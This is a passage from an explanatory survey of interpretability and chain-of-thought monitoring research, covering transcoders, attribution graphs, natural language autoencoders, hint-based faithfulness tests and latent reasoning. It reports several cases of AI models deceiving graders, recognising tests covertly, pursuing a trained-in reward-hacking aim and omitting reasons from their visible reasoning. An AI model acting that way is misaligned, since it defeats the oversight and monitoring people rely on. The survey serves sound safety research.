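A sparse autoencoder describes a hidden state but not how the model computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each autoencoder feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing a feature back through an MLP layer therefore produces either an enormous circuit or an account that mixes the layer's general behaviour with its response to one input.

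A transcoder imitates the layer's computation instead. Its encoder reads the list x that enters an MLP layer, and its decoder tries to produce what the layer would have added to the hidden state:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

Here x̂ is the transcoder's output. This loss differs from the autoencoder's only in its target, but a feature now describes a rule of the form "if the input contains one pattern, the layer adds another."

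Two transcoder features in different layers have a simple relationship. The earlier one adds its decoder direction d to the hidden state, and the later one reads the hidden state with its encoder direction e. The direct contribution from one to the other is therefore

a × (d · e),

where a is the activation of the earlier feature. Suppose a feature for "Dallas" has an activation of 3, and the product of the two directions is 0.5. It then contributes 1.5 to the input of a later feature for "Texas". The activation depends on the text, but the product d · e is the same for every text, so researchers can separate what is specific to one input from what is general.

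Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies the method to models of biological cells.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) showed how to use transcoders to follow a computation through a whole language model. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led from one prompt to one output token.

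They began by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the hidden state at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, the imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k),

summed over all layers k up to ℓ. With an ordinary transcoder, a concept that matters in ten layers may need ten linked features. Here a single feature can do the work, which makes the graphs much simpler. The sparsity penalty also levels off for strongly active features, so training has less reason to understate large activations. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features.

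Replacing the MLP neurons with these features gives a replacement model. In tests on an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

To study a prompt, the researchers correct the replacement's errors. If an entry in the MLP output should be 5.0 and the features produce 4.6, an error node supplies the missing 0.4. They also copy the original model's attention weights and hold them fixed, along with the scaling factors that keep its hidden states at a standard size. The corrected replacement then produces exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt. Like the remainder in Steerling-8B, error nodes make the sum exact but have no interpretation, and they show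 how much of the computation the features miss.

The graph's nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. Its edges are contributions, calculated as above for "Dallas" and "Texas" but also including information that attention carries between positions. The edges entering a feature add up to its input. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show what information moved between positions but not why.

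About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm estimates how much each node and edge influences the output, directly or through other nodes, and removes the least important ones. With the standard settings, it removes about nine in ten nodes but reduces the share of behaviour explained by only 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes remain, so researchers group those with related meanings by hand.

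### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have derived the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph contained both routes. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activated a group that promoted the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capitals features both strengthened features that promoted "Austin". A more direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" worked alongside these steps.

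A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested this account in Claude itself. After naming and grouping the features, they inhibited one group at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Claude answered with other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals.

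The most specific prediction was that if the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step, replacing it with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. The researchers used a second prompt, about Oakland, to identify the model's California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some required stronger changes.

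Other graphs revealed methods that the researchers had not expected. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one set of features for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum, and combined them to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit.

When a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different second line that ended naturally with "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the last word. They found such planning features in about half the poems they studied.

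These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the main steps within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, although follow-up experiments take longer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that lets researchers elsewhere produce these graphs for popular open models.

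### Training models to describe hidden states

Features and graphs still need a person, or another model, to interpret them. Some newer tools translate a hidden state directly into text.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's hidden states. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question in ordinary language. The software adds the hidden states under study to the oracle's own hidden states at the placeholders. Researchers train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as which tokens came just before a given position or what instructions the target model had received. They then ask about things that the text does not contain, hoping the oracle has learned to read hidden states in general.

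An oracle needs training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers to many of the most interesting questions about a model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this requirement by borrowing the basic idea of the sparse autoencoder. Their tool compresses a hidden state and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short text instead of a list of features.

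A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce h. Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and lists what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the hidden states, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden states from the lists. Without this stage, the verbalizer writes nonsense.
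2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each hidden state. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write those from which the reconstructor recovers h most accurately. The reconstructor improves at the same time, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's language from drifting too far from where it started.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured reconstruction with the score

1 − (reconstruction error / error when always guessing the average hidden state).

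If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The first stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raised this to 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative during the second stage. For example, they more often revealed a user's occupation when it could be inferred from the conversation. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, the result on one classification test rose only from 83 to 86 per cent.

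People can edit a description as well as read it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6, and found that the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and replaced related words to match. The reconstructor converted the original and edited texts into hidden states, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own state. The change worked only about half the time, with the second line often ending in "mouse" or "house".

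### What the descriptions revealed

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. The researchers suspected that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and they searched the data and found such examples. Nobody had thought of this possibility beforehand, so it would have been hard to ask an activation oracle the right question.

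In another test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions indicated that the model had calculated the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question. Descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers use them mainly to form hypotheses. They trust themes that recur across several tokens more than individual statements.

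The tool also uncovered a deception during training of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for a programming task prohibited macros, which are reusable shortcuts. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the tool's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the false statement as a way to mislead the grader.

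Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked 16 sets of tests for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised them. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions treated the situation as an evaluation. In ten sets, they flagged more than 5 per cent of the responses, and in seven of these ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, they flagged two of 50 ordinary internal coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

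To test whether natural language autoencoders help with a complete investigation, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim. Anthropic had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores answers during training, such as by adding chocolate to recipes. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover this aim without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea of a flawed scoring system that explained the behaviour. Natural language autoencoders didn't help agents that could search only the early training data, because it contained documents describing the flaws and a simple text search was enough to find them.

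The main practical limit is the amount of computation required. The second stage of training for Google's Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so examining every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Anthropic also wants tools of this kind for investigating real incidents and monitoring models in use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the models now do more of their reasoning without showing it in their written output. Some of the company's production monitors work by translating internal activity into text, but its researchers don't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

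### Newer ways to read hidden states

Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, traces some of the false details to the training objective. A description usually fits many possible hidden states, but the reconstructor must produce a single guess. Suppose one description fits the values −1 and 1 equally well, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. The best single guess for both is 0, with an expected squared error of 1, so training rewards them equally. Chen's method, Flow-NLA, models the full distribution of hidden states that fit a description, so it can distinguish the two. In tests on three families of open models, it kept the descriptions as useful as before and limited the growth of unsupported details.

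Researchers are also extending the tools to more models. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one language model to explain hidden states from several others. A small adapter for each model converts its hidden states into a form the shared model can process, so adding another model requires only a new adapter. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses natural language autoencoders to describe differences between hidden states.

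Another approach takes less compute and reads out single words instead of sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which identifies words that the model is ready to use, even if it never writes them. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a large amount of text to get one fixed table for each layer. Multiplying a hidden state by its layer's table produces a score for each word.

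Some positions produce very noisy tables that distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar hidden states, calculated a table for each group, and learned how much weight to give each table. The weighting mostly discarded the groups that gave poor results. The improved lens more reliably revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning.

The lens may also make it easier to explain individual neurons, without a separate dictionary of features and its reconstruction errors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used it to study what neurons add to the hidden state instead of what activates them. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" in response to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases that Shone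 and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

### Combining after-the-fact tools with built-in designs

Developers can also use what they learn from one model to build another. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025) describes CoCoMix, a method that applies a sparse autoencoder to the hidden states of a trained language model and uses the resulting features as concepts for training a new one.

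The new model learns to predict these concepts from its own hidden states, in addition to predicting the next token. It combines the predicted concepts into a list of numbers and inserts this list among its hidden states, where later layers can use it. The model therefore learns the probability

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁),

where x stands for tokens and c for concepts. Because the concepts take part in the computation, a person can inspect them or change them to steer the text.

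CoCoMix avoids the most laborious part of building a model like Steerling-8B, since nobody has to list concepts or label billions of passages. But someone still has to work out what each concept means, and any errors in the sparse autoencoder carry over to the new model. The ordinary hidden states also contain information that the concepts leave out, so Gao and colleagues classify CoCoMix as partly transparent.

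A concept bottleneck can also be part of an explanation tool, which leaves the model under study unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a system by Huang and colleagues that, like an activation oracle, answers questions about hidden states. The system first converts each state into a few learned concepts, so every answer must depend on concepts that a person can inspect.

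## The case for reading the reasoning a model writes out

Unlike natural language autoencoders, which translate hidden states into text after the fact, reasoning models write text on the way to their answers. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and the models learn to write a long chain of thought before answering. Each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the chain of thought can affect the answer. Anyone with access to the chain of thought can also read it.

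Supporters regard the chain of thought as a readable intermediate layer that makes a model more capable, not less. It doesn't require anyone to label concepts or remove connections. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports experiments in which writing out intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as squaring a number repeatedly, especially for models with few layers.

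### Why hard tasks need written steps

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, the stacks of attention and MLP layers described at the start. While a transformer computes a token, information moves only up the stack. A layer can read what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but the top layers' results can reach the bottom only through the token the model writes. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers can carry out therefore has to pass through the text.

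Suppose a model has to square 3 six times, keeping only the last two digits each time, and its layers can do only three squarings in one pass. The first pass takes it from 3 to 9, 81 and 61. If it writes "61", the next pass can start from that number and reach 21, 41 and 81. The written number is now part of the computation, so if a researcher changes it to 62, the next three results become 44, 36 and 96, and the final answer changes. If the model had only two squarings to do, it could finish in a single pass, and its written steps might have no effect on the answer.

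*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* proves a general version of this argument. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems. It cannot even decide whether a long list contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) adds that steps help little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but add real power if it grows in proportion to the length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between 10 steps and 1,000. Both results concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, and a trained model may not use its text so well.

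In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, made a case for reading models' reasoning. They argued that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough, and that people can normally understand the text because the model first learned to write by imitating people. On easier tasks a model may still think out loud, but only out of a tendency that could change. Even on hard tasks, some of the relevant reasoning may stay in the hidden states.

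### How long a hidden calculation can be

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made the argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one readable point and the next. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers has a depth of three, with four sums in the first step, two in the second and one in the third.

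For Google's Gemma 3 models, the researchers calculated upper limits on depth of 4,490 for the smallest version, with 1 billion weights, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. The largest model therefore has 27 times as many weights, but its depth limit is only about 2.6 times as high. Most of the extra weights let it do more computation at once rather than in sequence.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

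depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the hidden state and S is the number of tokens in the text. With 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32.

These figures limit how long a hidden calculation can be, but they don't show what a model does within that limit. They also depend on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model learned what its tokens mean from human-readable material and nobody has since given those tokens a different function. A chain of thought that later training happens to garble therefore still counts as readable.

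### Whether the answer depends on the text

If a model needs its written steps only for hard tasks, altering those steps should change its answers only on hard tasks. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes early tests of this kind that Lanham and colleagues ran on Claude models in 2023. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied greatly from task to task.

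*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) attributes such variation mainly to difficulty. When the researchers altered the reasoning on easy questions, models still reached the right answer. On hard questions, the models' answers followed the text even when it was wrong. In an analysis of 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation that the statistical model could explain, and the type of alteration for 0.8 per cent. Difficulty is relative to the model, so as models improve, their answers may no longer depend on the written reasoning in tasks where they do now.

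In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They took partial chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: they applied a probe to the hidden states, made the model answer immediately, and had a second language model look for an answer in the text alone.

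On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, well before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved more gradually. The researchers compared how quickly the probe and the second language model gained accuracy as the text grew. A difference of 0 means the text reveals the answer at the same rate as the hidden states. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions this model's text revealed the answer more slowly than its hidden states did.

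Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a model often moves from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Models can therefore write what looks like deliberation after they have settled on an answer. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent with almost no loss of performance.

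However, some of the apparent changes of mind in these texts reflect real changes inside the model. Boppana and colleagues found that sudden realisations and changes of direction occurred almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift.

Altering or shortening the reasoning text shows whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the text gives the real reasons for what the model wrote. The answer could follow closely from the written argument even if a factor missing from the text led the model to produce that argument.

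### Tests with planted hints

Many researchers assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make models interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

To test whether a model reports its real reasons, researchers can plant one in the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert or example questions whose correct answers followed a pattern. According to Young, these features changed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations.

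Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025. They asked multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA with and without a hint. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. If a hint changes 40 answers and the chain of thought acknowledges it in 10 of those cases, the faithfulness score is 25 per cent, before a correction for answers that would have changed by chance.

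They used six kinds of hint. Two were an answer suggested by a user and an earlier answer attributed to the model itself. Another marked the right option with a black square in a series of examples. The rest placed the answer in hidden data about the question, in the code of a grading program, or in a message about unauthorised access. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Unfaithful explanations were longer than faithful ones, so detail was not a sign of faithfulness. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

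Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge sticking to an earlier answer, with an acknowledgement rate of 35.5 per cent.

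The chain of thought is also much more complete than the explanation most users see. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought first and then a separate answer for the user, which may include a short explanation. In a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 55.4 per cent of the cases it examined mentioned the hint only in the chain of thought.

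Anthropic reported that the hint test no longer worked on its newer models because they hardly used hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* challenges this with a rerun of the test on 30 models. An automated research system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the rerun under a person's direction. All ten Claude models in the test still followed hints, although the newer ones did so less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often but rarely mentioned them.

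All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap came from the method, because a model that changes to a correct answer may have solved the problem on its second attempt without using the hint. When the analysis excluded questions that a model sometimes solved unaided, the median gap fell to 19 points. An earlier study, which Young cites, found a larger gap in DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, where the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

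The exact percentages may not be reliable. The rerun could not reproduce the original results for DeepSeek-R1, and the score depended heavily on which language model judged the text. Claude 3 Opus gave a result close to the published one, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same texts as much more faithful. Young similarly found that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave scores up to 12.9 points apart. For many of the newest models, outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

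OpenAI can read the full text of its models' reasoning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. More capable models have not automatically become more open about what they are doing.

### Reasoning that is incomplete but informative

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the hint tests set the wrong standard. It proposed treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad instead of a full report. A person who sees at a glance that a note gives the answer as "A" doesn't need to work anything out on paper. All three of Anthropic's hints that METR replicated were this easy for the models it studied.

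METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. Another hid it in an email exchange about a brainteaser. The researchers paired the clues with maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, and asked for a number instead of a multiple-choice answer to rule out lucky guesses. They classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if a model gave the clue's solution a probability of 1 per cent or less when it wrote no reasoning.

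The study used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge that it used the clue, while the relaxed one requires only that it show every major step in working out the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The relaxed definition accepts this because the calculation is visible, even though the stated source is false.

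METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. Of the 21,272 runs in which the models needed written reasoning to use the clue, only three plausibly failed the relaxed standard. Under the strict standard, the models were unreliable even with complex clues. The written reasoning was therefore a good guide to how a model reached its answer, but much less useful for learning why it took that approach.

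For some purposes, the relaxed standard may be enough. Given the reasoning but not the clue, OpenAI's o3 detected 99.3 per cent of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those in which it hadn't. Even when the clues were so easy that the models needed no written reasoning, it detected about 99 per cent.

Models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt that made them rely on the clues consistently. METR acknowledged that the prompt could also have made them mention the clues more often, which may have improved the results. It tried more difficult prompts as well, but it tested only models from 2025.

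### What could make written reasoning less informative

Korbak and colleagues warned that changes in training or architecture could reduce the value of reading a model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards a useful chain of thought whether or not people can follow it, so more of this training could move the reasoning away from ordinary language. Developers might also reward reasoning for being short or sounding acceptable, which can train a model to leave things out. Training a model to give final answers that people like can indirectly have a similar effect, because the same weights produce the answers and the reasoning. New architectures could remove the need to write intermediate steps at all.

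In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with a reward for reaching correct answers in fewer tokens, then had another language model rate its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and for clarity. The geometric mean of the two ratings on GPQA-Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps.

They then tried to reverse the loss with a further stage of training. For each question, the model wrote several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The training rewarded a chain of thought for making its own answer more predictable:

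reward = [log p(answer | its own reasoning) − log (average p(answer | each sampled reasoning))] / length of the answer.

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4 on average over all the samples, the part in brackets is log 2, or about 0.69. If the answer is equally likely whatever the reasoning, the reward is zero. A second term discouraged the model from changing which answers follow from a given text, so that it could not invent a private code.

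On GPQA-Diamond, this stage recovered 56.3 per cent of the lost score and kept 80.2 per cent of the saving in tokens. Recovering more of the score on that benchmark meant giving up more of the saving. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the stage recovered 23.6 per cent of the lost score. This reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a text can make an answer predictable without giving the real reasons for it. However, Anwar and colleagues report that faithfulness also improved.

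### Reasoning in hidden states

Writing every intermediate result as text is inefficient. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while the hidden state that produced it may contain thousands of numbers. Some researchers therefore feed the model's hidden states back into it as input. In COCONUT, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the final hidden state becomes the next input, and the model writes no token for that step. Tools that translate hidden states into text might recover some of the reasoning, but it would no longer be readable by default.

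A more recent design keeps the text and adds a second path. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine each new token with the hidden state that produced it:

next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e).

Here h is the last hidden state from the top layer, e is the embedding of the token just written, and W_H and W_G are tables of learned weights. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each entry from the hidden state is passed on.

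The researchers trained models with 1 billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. These models matched or came close to ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and generating each token took less than 1 per cent more computation. They also often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if they no longer had to write out some intermediate results.

Training takes more computation because the software has to run some batches of text through the model two or three times. In one stable schedule, 75 per cent of batches needed one pass, 22 per cent two and 3 per cent three, an average of 1.28 passes per batch. The added computation offsets part of the saving in data.

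Feeding hidden states back into a model sharply increases how much reasoning it can do without writing it out. One pass in the earlier example had a depth of 2,624, so over 1,000 steps that each build on the previous step's hidden state, the longest hidden calculation has a depth of about 2.6 million. This is true even if the model writes a token at every step, because information can bypass the tokens.

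Looped transformers take a more moderate approach, running the same block of layers several times before writing each token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reports that such models have matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Kahn also describes reports that OpenAI used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

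Raschka notes in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress a chain of thought. Reusing layers adds computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would. A looped model may need to write fewer steps, but a larger model without loops may too.

One outside test suggests that Astra can do an unusual amount of reasoning without writing it out. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) compares OpenAI models working without reasoning tokens. The task length at which Astra succeeded half the time was roughly four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times that of GPT-4. This shows that Astra can reason more internally, but not which part of its design or training made that possible. Sheffield and colleagues also consider the cause of Astra's less revealing text unclear, though they think greater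 depth may have contributed.

A text diffusion model's hidden depth depends heavily on what counts as a readable step. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that revises a whole passage over as many as 48 rounds. If people can read the intermediate versions, the model's hidden depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable standard model. If they can't, the depth is roughly 48 times greater.

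### Making readable steps binding

Other researchers want to keep the readable steps and make sure the output always depends on them. Young describes an early version, Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a computer program and separate software runs it to get the answer. This design guarantees that the answer follows from the written steps. It suits arithmetic and logic, but many open-ended questions can't be translated into code.

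*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes extending the idea to general language models. Neuro-symbolic models combine neural networks with symbols and explicit rules. Yang wants several readable checkpoints within the computation, each with a meaning fixed in advance. Later steps must use the values at these checkpoints, so changing a value changes what follows.

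Yang's example is a customer service agent that handles a refund request. In a hypothetical version, a neural network reads the customer's message and fills in the item, the price and the damage. A rule then calculates a refund of £80, and the payment step uses that number. If a supervisor changes the number to £50, the agent pays £50. By contrast, a model could write "£50" in a chain of thought and still pay £80.

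NLProlog, an existing system, works in a similar way. It answers questions by constructing a proof from explicit steps, and uses a neural network to judge whether differently worded statements match. For example, it might combine "the museum lies in Lyon" with "Lyon is located in France" because the network rates "lies in" and "is located in" as similar. A person can read and change the steps of the proof, but the similarity ratings remain opaque. The refund agent would have the same limitation, because its checkpoint would show the price it used but not why the network extracted that price from the message.

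Yang aims to leave most of the model unrestricted and require readable values only at a few important points, because making every part readable would prevent the network from storing many concepts in superposition.

The proposal has not been tested in a large language model, and Yang reports no experiments. Existing neuro-symbolic models mostly have small neural networks and work on narrow tasks. A general version would need a vocabulary of symbols that covers almost any subject. To show how difficult this is, Yang cites Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge by hand. Yang hopes to merge existing collections of symbols automatically rather than write them by hand. Designers would also have to decide which kinds of knowledge to express as exact rules and which to leave to the network's judgements of similarity.

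## The case for settling for partial explanations

Yang's checkpoints would deliberately leave most of a model unreadable. Some researchers who study ordinary models similarly think that a complete readable account of a capable model is impossible or not worth the effort, and that people should judge an explanation by whether it helps with a particular task, such as catching a model that cheats.

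Those who would settle for partial explanations mainly criticize mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the detailed computations inside a network, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Attribution graphs and weight-sparse models are both examples of this approach. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more of this work, in which he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field was taking the wrong approach.

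### The argument from complexity

According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, mechanistic interpretability has "failed to provide insight into AI behavior" despite years of effort, because it rests on the flawed assumption that people can understand a very complex system by taking it apart and explaining the pieces. They prefer a top-down approach that starts with patterns many neurons produce together.

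Counting possible descriptions makes part of this argument exact. There are at most 2ᵏ descriptions of length k bits, so if the facts stored in a model could have 2ⁿ different combinations of values, at least one description must fit 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ or more different models. If a model stores a billion unrelated yes-or-no facts, a 500-page book with 2,000 characters per page and 8 bits per character holds 8 million bits, enough to record at most 0.8 per cent of them. Better writing wouldn't help much, because no general rule generates facts such as people's birthdays or the spelling of place names.

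The calculation rules out a short complete description of the model, but not a long one that people consult one entry at a time. It also allows a short account of how the model stores and retrieves facts in general, just as a person can understand how a telephone directory works without knowing any of the numbers. Whether the short account's omissions matter depends on the question. It could easily leave out one unusual rule, such as behaving better during tests, and that rule might be what a safety researcher most needs to know.

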